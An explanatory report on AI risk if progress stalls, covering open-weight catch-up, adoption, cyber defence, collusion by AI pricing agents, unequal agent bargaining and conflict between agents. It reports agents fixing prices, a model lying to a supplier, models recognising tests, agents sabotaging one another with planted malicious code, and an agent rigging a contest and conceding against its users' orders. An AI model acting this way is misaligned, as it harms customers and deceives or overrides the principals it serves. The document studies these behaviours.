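While the leading models keep improving, a lag of this size means that only a few companies have the best abilities. Once the leading models stop improving, the others catch up. If the last real improvement came in January and the lag was ten months, anyone could download an equally good model by November. If an older trend continued, models this good would later run on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched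 the frontier within a year.

The followers might not catch up after some kinds of stall. If progress stopped because the last step was very expensive, they would need similar funding or a cheaper method. An agreement to stop progress could also forbid open releases. Followers who train on the outputs of leading models would have less to copy if the leaders kept their best systems private. But a shortage of new ideas or data would do little to stop the followers, since they would only need to repeat what somebody had already done.

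Prices would also fall, because companies that sell equally good products have to compete on price. According to Milkweed, a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, cost roughly $40 at first and $0.10 within two years. Businesses also buy much newer models, and Ramp found that the average price they paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68. Expensive new models are one likely reason the average had risen before that. In a stall, there would be no new models to push it up again.

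Many buyers already choose models that are less capable than the best. Ramp heard from companies that make staff use a standard model by default because it is good enough and cheaper. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* suggests that the growth of Chinese models among businesses may be overrated, but is still a sign that many customers care about cost.

### Whether slow adoption limits the danger

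A product can be cheap and available long before people use it much. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, and that its large effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden jump in what models can do doesn't necessarily change the economy suddenly.

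Their historical example is the electrification of factories. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. AI faces similar obstacles. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down where a model could learn it. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing takes time and can still miss problems. A sepsis-detection tool from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

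Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption has since been fast by the simplest measure, the share of businesses using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's figure for that month as 55.9%, which may well come from the same data. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. But more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and an organisation can use AI without paying for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives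 a similar figure, 88% for 2025, but describes the use of agents as still early.

Spending is much more uneven. According to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), the top 1% of American businesses spent over 600 times as much per employee in July as the typical company, which spent about $12. If the typical company doubled its spending every year, it would need more than nine years to reach the top 1%'s July level. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that total AI spending on Ramp grew by 1.65% in October. At that monthly rate, the typical company would need more than thirty years, although falling prices mean that use grows faster than spending.

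Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore mostly right so far that deep use of AI spreads slowly, even though more than half of businesses have started using it very quickly. But their argument is about speed, and a long stall would give slow adopters the time they need, just as factory owners did eventually rebuild their factories. Slow adoption is a better reason to expect the risks of a world crowded with agents to build up gradually than to expect them not to arrive.

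It also slows some buyers more than others. A hospital has to consider its regulator, insurers and patients before it gives an agent access to its records, while a gang that wants to steal those records can start using an agent right away.

### Hostile buyers

Suppose each of n buyers has the same chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

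| Buyers (n) | Risk if p is one in a million | Risk if p is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |

If each customer adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per year, a seller with a thousand customers could accept the total risk. With a million customers, a disaster within a year is more likely than not, even if the model hasn't changed.

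Most buyers don't want to cause a disaster. A one-in-a-million chance that a given buyer causes one might mean that one buyer in 100,000 tries and one attempt in ten succeeds. Sellers can lower the risk by turning away dangerous customers, and everyone else can lower it by making attempts less likely to succeed.

The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose they all rely on one kind of weakness, which has a 10% chance of existing. Each buyer's chance of success is one in 100,000 if it exists and zero if it doesn't. The average risk per buyer is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster among a million buyers is 10%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. The expected number of disasters is one in both cases, but if the shared weakness exists, there would probably be about ten.

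Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests can prevent much misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A criminal who wants to break into a company might ask for a summary of an employee's public posts and then for a friendly email that mentions the employee's dog, but a salesperson might too. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack lands, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, or checks on people who order the materials for a biological weapon.

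The seller of a closed model can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had detected and disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used its model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can cut off their access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove these models' guardrails. It reports that Britain's AI institute found the best of them only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so an attacker could wait a few months and use an open-weight model instead.

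### Time to repair

Defenders can buy the same tools as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this often favours defenders, who can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attack. This is partly why the two researchers oppose limiting powerful AI to a few holders. A model that refused to look for bugs could not help the people who maintain a power grid find weaknesses in it, while a determined enemy could train its own model.

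In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. In a June review, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them, the ability defenders need most. That same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. If open-weight models take six or seven months to catch up, Epoch AI's latest estimate for hacking, a program like this gives defenders about half a year before attackers have a similar model without safeguards.

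Half a year is enough only if repairs reach users in time, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published in the source code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

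A stall in AI progress would help with much of this. When models improve every few months, each new one may find holes that the last one missed, so defenders never finish. If models stopped improving, defenders could run the best one over the same software until it found nothing more, and attackers would then have trouble finding anything either. Browser makers would also have time to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it. Software that changes constantly would benefit less, because new code can introduce new holes.

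The same formula gives a rough idea of how much extra time helps defenders. If each of 100,000 buyers has a one-in-a-million chance of success per year, the risk is 9.5% a year and 63% over ten years. If repairs halve each buyer's chance every year, the ten-year risk falls to 18%. But if the number of buyers also doubles every year, the ten-year risk is 63% again. In a stalled world, the annual risk therefore falls only if repairs reduce each buyer's chance of success faster than the number of buyers grows.

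Defenders are more likely to keep up with attackers in software than in disease. Chan and colleagues note that attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI in largely digital areas. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. A long stall in AI progress would leave time to build vaccine factories and to check orders for dangerous genetic material, but somebody would have to pay for this during years when the models were not becoming more alarming.

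Even in software, the weakest defenders may be the last to benefit. The large companies in a program like Glasswing have security teams that can act on what a model finds. A small hospital may run old equipment that nobody repairs any more, and if it resembles the typical company in Ramp's data, it spends about $12 per employee a month on AI. An attacker who can rent the same model for a few hundred dollars has no reason to start with a well-defended target.

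## Markets run by AI agents: price collusion and unequal bargaining

A shop might use one AI agent to set its prices and another to bargain with suppliers, while its rivals and customers use agents of their own. This can leave the public worse off even if no business intends harm and every agent does what its owner asked. Sellers' agents may learn to stop competing with each other, and people with weaker agents may get worse terms than people with stronger ones.

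### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose three shops sell the same bottled water, which costs them $1 a bottle, and customers always go to the cheapest shop. If the shops compete, the price falls to about $1 and nobody makes a profit. If they all charge $2, each shop makes $100 a day.

The shops' agents can raise their prices from $1 to $2 without exchanging messages. One agent raises its price and keeps it there if the others follow. If they don't, it lowers its price again and has lost nothing, because sales at $1 earned no profit.

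Once the price is $2, any shop could charge $1.99 and take nearly the whole $300. But the others can see the new price. If they drop to $1 the next morning and stay there, the first shop gains about $200 on one day and loses $100 on every day after. Agents that expect this will keep their prices at $2, which economists call tacit collusion.

The general condition is short. Let n be the number of sellers and M their combined profit per period at the high price. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a dollar of profit in the next period is worth now. A seller that keeps to the high price earns M/n in every period, which is worth M/(n(1 − δ)) in total. A seller that undercuts earns about M once and then nothing. Collusion therefore holds if

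M / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

M cancels out, so the condition is the same for small and large markups. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. Collusion gets harder as sellers are added because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by taking the rest.

A "period" here is the time between a seller's price cut and its rivals' response. If money loses value at 10% a year, δ is 0.91 when rivals respond once a year and about 0.9999998 when they respond every minute. A water shop whose rivals respond within a minute gains about 14 cents by undercutting them, then loses $100 a day. Taken literally, the condition would then hold for more than five million sellers. That number is absurd as a forecast, but it means that impatience won't break up collusion among agents that watch each other constantly. Breaking it up would take something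 else, such as a newcomer or a seller that refuses to follow.

High prices can last when the condition holds, but they aren't guaranteed. Charging $1 forever is also stable in this model, since no shop can profit by raising its price alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents settle on the high price.

### What pricing programs do in experiments

Economists first tried this with simple learning programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had pairs of these programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Each program kept a table of how well each price had paid off and updated it by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and hadn't been told to cooperate, but they still ended up with roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut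 its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again, a milder version of the punishment in the model.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, more than most real shops could run. Language models don't have this problem, because they already have general knowledge and take instructions in ordinary language. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes these as the features that make them plausible pricing agents for real businesses.

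In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds. The instructions asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level. They were lower when the instructions added a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, but still above the competitive level. A shop owner could write either set of instructions without thinking about collusion, so the owner's intentions are a poor guide to what the agents will do.

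In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described a pricing game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

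The result with the private channel is hard to explain except as collusion. The result without it is less clear, because sellers of identical goods would also match each other's prices to the penny if they were competing hard. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the shared price was above cost, and Anthropic published neither the profits nor the number of games. But the games had three to eight sellers, compared with two in the earlier studies, and the agents needed three rounds rather than hundreds of thousands.

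### Vending-Bench Arena

The longest-running public test of this kind is Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs. A model gets $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email and set prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. The instructions strongly emphasize profit. Andon Labs threatened to shut down the less profitable agents when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, according to a reference page called *Andon Labs*.

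A game from July 2026 closely resembled the water example, but with real models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, when the others agreed, immediately cut its own to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight (Сизов, 2026). Opus accused Sol of manipulation and later matched its price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus, but the management never intervened.

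Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin and could hope to triple its sales. It risked little because once its rivals matched the cut, everyone still made 64 cents a bottle. Threatening to match a one-cent cut deters undercutting far less than threatening to go back to selling at cost. Agents that respond to price cuts only by matching them can keep undercutting each other a penny at a time, which is good for customers.

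The Claude models have varied a lot from one version to the next. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. Anthropic trained its successor, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, explains that the company removed this training because it had contributed to dishonesty. In the solo version of the test, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 at maximum reasoning effort, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the setting below, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971.

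Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking seen in earlier versions. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted prices about twice as high from suppliers. It still fixed prices, though less often. In one case its reasoning considered whether a plan was collusion that might get it reported, but it then agreed to the plan and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Opus 4.8 also earned less, though some of the drop probably had nothing to do with the missing training, since the drop was much smaller at the lower effort setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled up the model's memory. Still, the comparison suggests that making a model behave better can make it worse at bargaining, which customers who want profit may not welcome.

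Price-fixing came back within weeks in another set of business simulations, where Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counted cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Claude Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In five Arena games, only Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5, which also finished last, called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization".

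Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The other two models in those games didn't collude either, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. So a model can make good money without a cartel, and developers can probably train most explicit price-fixing out of their models.

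A model's tendency to collude matters more if AI progress stalls. While companies release new models every few months, a version that tends to collude will soon be out of date. If progress stopped, sellers might use the last version for years. A single seller that won't collude can also break a cartel, as long as it can supply the customers it wins. With only a few base models on the market, whether such a seller exists may depend on how one or two companies trained their models.

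It is unclear how well these results predict behaviour outside the test. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often seemed to know they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to excuse itself. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had recalled details of the research paper describing the test. The model suspected that a bankrupt supplier was a trap, placed only small orders and came twelfth. Models may collude more than they would in a real shop if they know nobody will get hurt, or less if they think they are taking an exam.

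### Whether real markets are different

Laboratory markets leave out much of what keeps prices down. New firms can't enter, the goods are often identical, and simulated customers usually respond to prices by a fixed formula instead of haggling. In the water example, a fourth shop could open and charge $1.50. Cheap AI agents might help it by making a small shop easier to run. But the newcomer's agent might also notice that the other shops charge $2 and do the same.

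Variety among products is a weaker objection. Prices still rose in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues, where customers didn't treat the products as identical. When some customers prefer a rival's brand, undercutting wins fewer of them, but a price war also does less damage.

Buyers' agents that check every price every minute can make collusion harder or easier, because an undercutter gains customers faster but public prices also let rivals catch it faster. Large orders do more to discourage collusion. If a hotel invites bids for a year's supply of bottled water, the first seller to undercut the collusive price can win a year's profit, and its rivals can't respond until the contract ends. In the model, this lengthens the period from one minute back to a year. Buyers' agents could do the same for households by pooling their orders.

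The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it by looking for sudden changes in pricing patterns that would be expected from software. Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted it, but only if they had local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The rise took about a year to appear.

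This pattern is difficult to explain without weaker competition. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a station with no rivals should have benefited too. The increase happened even though drivers had price-comparison apps, so the laboratory results can't just be an artefact of passive customers. However, Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software. Petrol is also an unusually favourable case for collusion, since it hardly varies between stations, each station has only a few local rivals, and German law makes stations report price changes almost immediately. The results are therefore weak evidence about markets with many sellers and varied products, such as shoes, or about language models, which the stations weren't using.

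### When one side has the better agent

Collusion raises the price for every customer. Bargaining between agents can also leave individual customers with bad deals, even in a competitive market.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. The company gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for them without human help. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

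For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical purchase. The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

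People with the weaker agent mostly failed to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The earlier coffee example helps explain this. The café gains at any price below $300, so an owner who pays $280 sees a good deal and doesn't know that a better agent would have got the coffee for $220.

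These were colleagues trading things they no longer wanted, in a market that Anthropic had not tried to make competitive. Strangers would probably bargain harder, and they might also lie. Opus 5.5, the model that refused every cartel, told one supplier that it was currently paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying another $1.35. The supplier matched the invented price. This lie cost a simulated business money, but a shop's agent could lie to a customer's agent in the same way.

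Agents can also be bad at shopping around. In 2025 Microsoft built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, where customers' agents searched for businesses' agents and ordered from them. All the models it tested tended to take the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If buyers' agents behave like this, sellers have more reason to reply faster than to cut their prices.

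If AI progress stalled, some of these gaps would narrow, because cheap models would catch up with the best ones and nobody would have to bargain with an agent two generations old. But two people with the same model could still get different results, because one can pay for more reasoning or give the agent better information. A furniture chain that makes a million sales a year can spend heavily on an agent that earns an extra $2 on each, while a customer buying one sofa has no comparable reason to spend more than a few dollars. After a million negotiations, the chain's agent will also have learned which arguments work on customers' agents.

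An unequal bargain mostly moves money from one person to another, while high prices under collusion also stop some people from buying at all. Unequal bargaining is therefore less wasteful than collusion, but it is still harmful if the people with weaker agents are usually the poorer ones.

### Where competition law struggles

Competition law mostly restricts agreements between firms. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. European Union law covers agreements and "concerted practices", which still require some form of contact between firms. A shop that independently matches a rival's price breaks neither law.

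Price fixing is easier to prosecute when people agree to it and use software to carry it out. In 2015 an American poster seller pleaded guilty to fixing prices on Amazon with competitors through pricing software. Agents that collude over a private channel leave similar evidence, and possibly better evidence, because they write down their reasons. After one of its deals, Opus 4.8 wrote that "the collusion held perfectly", a kind of note prosecutors rarely find from a human manager.

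It is less clear who would be responsible. Firms are generally responsible for what their employees agree to, and a court might well treat an agent's emails the same way. But in a criminal case in the United States, prosecutors normally have to show that someone intended to fix prices. An owner who told an agent to maximise profit and never read its messages may not have intended to.

When agents collude by watching a public listings board, they may never have made an agreement. A court could hardly order shops to ignore each other's prices, because competing shops also match each other's price cuts. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should instead forbid pricing programs that support collusion, and that investigators should test for them. They could give an agent made-up price histories and see whether it responds to a rival's small price cut with a price war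 and then returns to the old price, even though costs haven't changed.

Such a test would have been easier to apply to the old learning programs than to language models. Fish and colleagues found that adding one phrase to the instructions changed the price, so a regulator would have to test each shop's agent with that shop's instructions. The agent might also recognise the test. And an agent that competes fiercely against one rival might settle into high prices with another, so the regulator would have to test the sellers in a market together. Rules beyond competition law might do this better, for example by requiring tests of whole markets before agents enter them.

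Shared software is another gap in antitrust law. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords had given it private data that it used to set their competitors' rents. The government could therefore point to an exchange of information. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. Three water shops that separately subscribe to the same agent would probably be treated like the hotels, as separate competitors, even though one model set all their prices.

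## Conflict between agents that serve different principals

The pricing agents in the previous section harmed their customers by cooperating, but agents with different owners can also do harm by cooperating too little. In the coffee example, the café's agent and the roaster's agent lost a possible gain of $100 because neither would compromise. When the two sides can also damage each other, by deleting files or firing missiles, a failed negotiation can do much more harm than a lost sale.

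Conflict between capable parties is puzzling because a fight uses up part of what they are fighting over, so there should be some deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight anyway. Much of his answer also applies to companies and AI agents, as long as each side can hurt the other.

### Why a deal usually exists

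Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fight costs them c_A and c_B. On average, fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If they agree instead that A gets a share x and B gets the rest, both do better than by fighting when

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If A's probability of winning, p, is 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 to the fighting itself, any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than fighting. The range is as wide as the two losses combined, so a deal exists whenever fighting causes any such loss.

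But the two sides may disagree about who would win. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, it won't accept a share below 0.7. If B thinks A's chance is 0.5, it won't give A more than 0.6. No split satisfies both sides when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than their combined costs of conflict. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2.

Comparing evidence may not settle the disagreement because, as Fearon points out, each side has a reason to lie: looking stronger brings a better deal. Each side therefore ignores the other's claims of strength, even true ones. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining the Japanese plan of attack would have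 helped Russia stop it.

The model also assumes that the parties can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, since one side can pay the other or they can draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will attack unless its share is at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.55. They might both like a deal that gives A 0.6 of the territory, but each would do better by signing it and then attacking first. A court with a police force could solve this problem, but states don't have one.

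Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first starts many wars by itself, because states often remain at peace for years with the same weapons. This advantage probably does more harm by narrowing the range of workable deals, which makes bluffing and mistaken estimates more dangerous.

A change in relative power creates a similar problem. Suppose an oil field will bring in the same income every year for ten years. B would win a fight for it today with probability 0.6, but by next year A will have better weapons and B's chance will be only 0.2. Fighting costs each side a tenth of whatever income remains. If B fights now, it can expect half of the total, or five years' income. If B waits, it can expect only a tenth of the remaining nine years' income, because A has no reason to offer more than B could get by fighting. Even if A also hands over all of this year's income, B ends up with only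 1.9 years' income. A would gladly promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

If B's chance were going to fall only to 0.55, waiting would be worth up to 5.05 years' income, and peace would barely be possible. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems that Fearon describes.

A stall should therefore make this kind of war less likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before advanced AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A country that expected its rival to become unbeatable within a year would have a reason to attack immediately. If models had stopped improving, it would have much less to fear from waiting. The most dangerous time might be the first months of a stall, when the leader could see its rivals catching up and might want to use its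 advantage before losing it. After that, power would depend more on chips and factories, which take longer to build.

### Threats made binding in advance

Agents might also become too good at making binding commitments, including threats. A blackmailer who threatens to destroy a company's records usually gains nothing by destroying them once the company has refused to pay, so the company has some reason to call the bluff. If the blackmailer has set up a program that will destroy the records automatically, refusing is much riskier.

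In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) warns of "commitment races". In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, but if both do this at once, they crash. The centre's later *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a version with two AIs, each of which can lock its successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

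Suppose two agents are dividing $100. If neither commits in advance, they get $50 each. If only one commits to demanding $60, it gets $60 and the other gets $40. If both commit, the deal collapses and they get nothing. When neither can see whether the other has committed, there is a stable pattern in which each agent commits 20% of the time, so both commit in 4% of negotiations. Each agent then earns $48 on average, less than the $50 it would get if neither could commit. In a market with a million such negotiations a day, 40,000 would collapse.

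Clifton suggests that agents could make more careful commitments, such as fighting only if the other side refuses a particular fair split. This works if both sides roughly agree on what is fair. Clifton also describes "surrogate goals". For example, a company could make its agent respond to threats against a worthless file as it would to threats against customer records, and make the file slightly easier to threaten. Blackmailers would then prefer to threaten the file, and the company would lose nothing important if they carried out the threat. But blackmailers have to believe that the agent would really pay to save a worthless file, and they have good reason to doubt it.

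### What changes when the parties are AI agents

AI agents could solve some of these problems better than people do. They can exchange thousands of offers in the time a human negotiator takes to read one. Clifton points out that if both sides trusted the same simulation of a conflict, they could divide what is at stake according to its result instead of fighting. In a world without an intelligence explosion, they might ask the same base model who would win. They would still have to give it accurate information, and they would still have an incentive to lie.

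Agents might also be able to read each other's code. Clifton describes a construction by Tennenholtz in which a program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise refuses. If two owners both submit this program, the programs cooperate, and neither owner can gain by secretly submitting a different one. Today's agents are harder to check because two of them may run on the same model but have different private instructions, and nobody can yet read a large model's parameters and reliably predict what it will do. An owner could also show one program and run another.

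Other features of agents make conflict more likely. They act so quickly that they can do a lot of damage before a person notices, and they may follow instructions too literally. A human lawyer can phone a client and suggest taking money instead of the house, but an agent told to get the house may not be allowed to accept anything else. The prize is then indivisible in practice, even if the agent's owner would have been happy to divide it.

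Reputation also restrains people, because someone who breaks a promise may need the other side's trust again. Anthropic notes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose" and no court to appeal to. Their owners do have reputations, which helps when the other side knows who the owners are. If AI progress stalled for a long time, base models might acquire reputations too, since people would have years to learn which ones keep their promises and which ones give in to threats.

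### Three agents and one program

In the same research as its pricing game, Anthropic gave three copies of one model contradictory jobs. Each copy had its own virtual machine and orders to convert a Python program on a fourth machine into another language. Anthropic assigned each copy a different language and didn't tell it about the others. It ran 120 of these four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

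All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They repeatedly shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and planted malicious code. Some of the code copied itself, and some was disguised as another agent's work.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a way to end the conflict. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes across models, the agents apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

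This is a large improvement, but Anthropic found that more capable models weren't reliably more cooperative. Its Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards, so some episodes that ended in a truce had involved a successful attack. More capable agents could use force sooner because they were better at it. The two older models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do, and kept escalating.

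In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best. Like the Mafia's lotteries, this gave everyone a chance at a prize they couldn't share. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result, which meant giving up on what their users had told them to do. If three companies had owned these agents, two might have learned afterwards that their agents had conceded the project. A truce is usually better than sabotage, but the principals may not have wanted this one.

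The agents in each episode were copies of the same model, which probably helped them agree. A peaceful agent might do badly against one that never accepts a truce. Much of the sabotage depended on the agents' administrator rights on the shared machine. A company could prevent most of it by limiting those rights and checking that it hadn't given its agents contradictory orders. That is harder when the agents belong to rivals with no common administrator.

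### Simulated military crises

A fight over a Python program is much less serious than a catastrophe. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a forum post, says there has been little compelling explanation of why many aligned AIs would have catastrophic effects together. One commenter replied that human states have nearly caused a nuclear war several times, and that AIs loyal to different humans would be in a similar position. This is a reasonable answer if the AIs have weapons or influence the people who do.

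Agents are most likely to fight without human approval in computer networks, where waiting for a person can mean losing. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how a conflict between one state's offensive agent and another's defensive agent could escalate. The attacker learns that more aggressive attacks get further, and the defender learns that disrupting the attacker works better than blocking it. Each agent is doing its job, but the attacks could eventually damage something outside the network. The scenario is hypothetical, and SIPRI has no case of it happening.

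Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, 95% of the games included the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulated accidents made its chosen attack more severe.

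No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side de-escalate only 25% of the time. The models also bluffed often. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had said they would. In the one game between two copies of Claude, each found the other highly credible, but they still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

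GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that a model can therefore seem safe in one test and be dangerous in another. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change.

It is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. Every game produced a winner, so the players had little reason to seek a compromise. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a different game in which the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. Both sides avoided war, even after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

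League and Dawson made only a few runs, and they say they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. If objectives are the main cause, that is only partly reassuring, because agents that work for principals nearly always have objectives. An army, for example, is more likely to ask its AI for a plan to win than to let the AI choose the goal.

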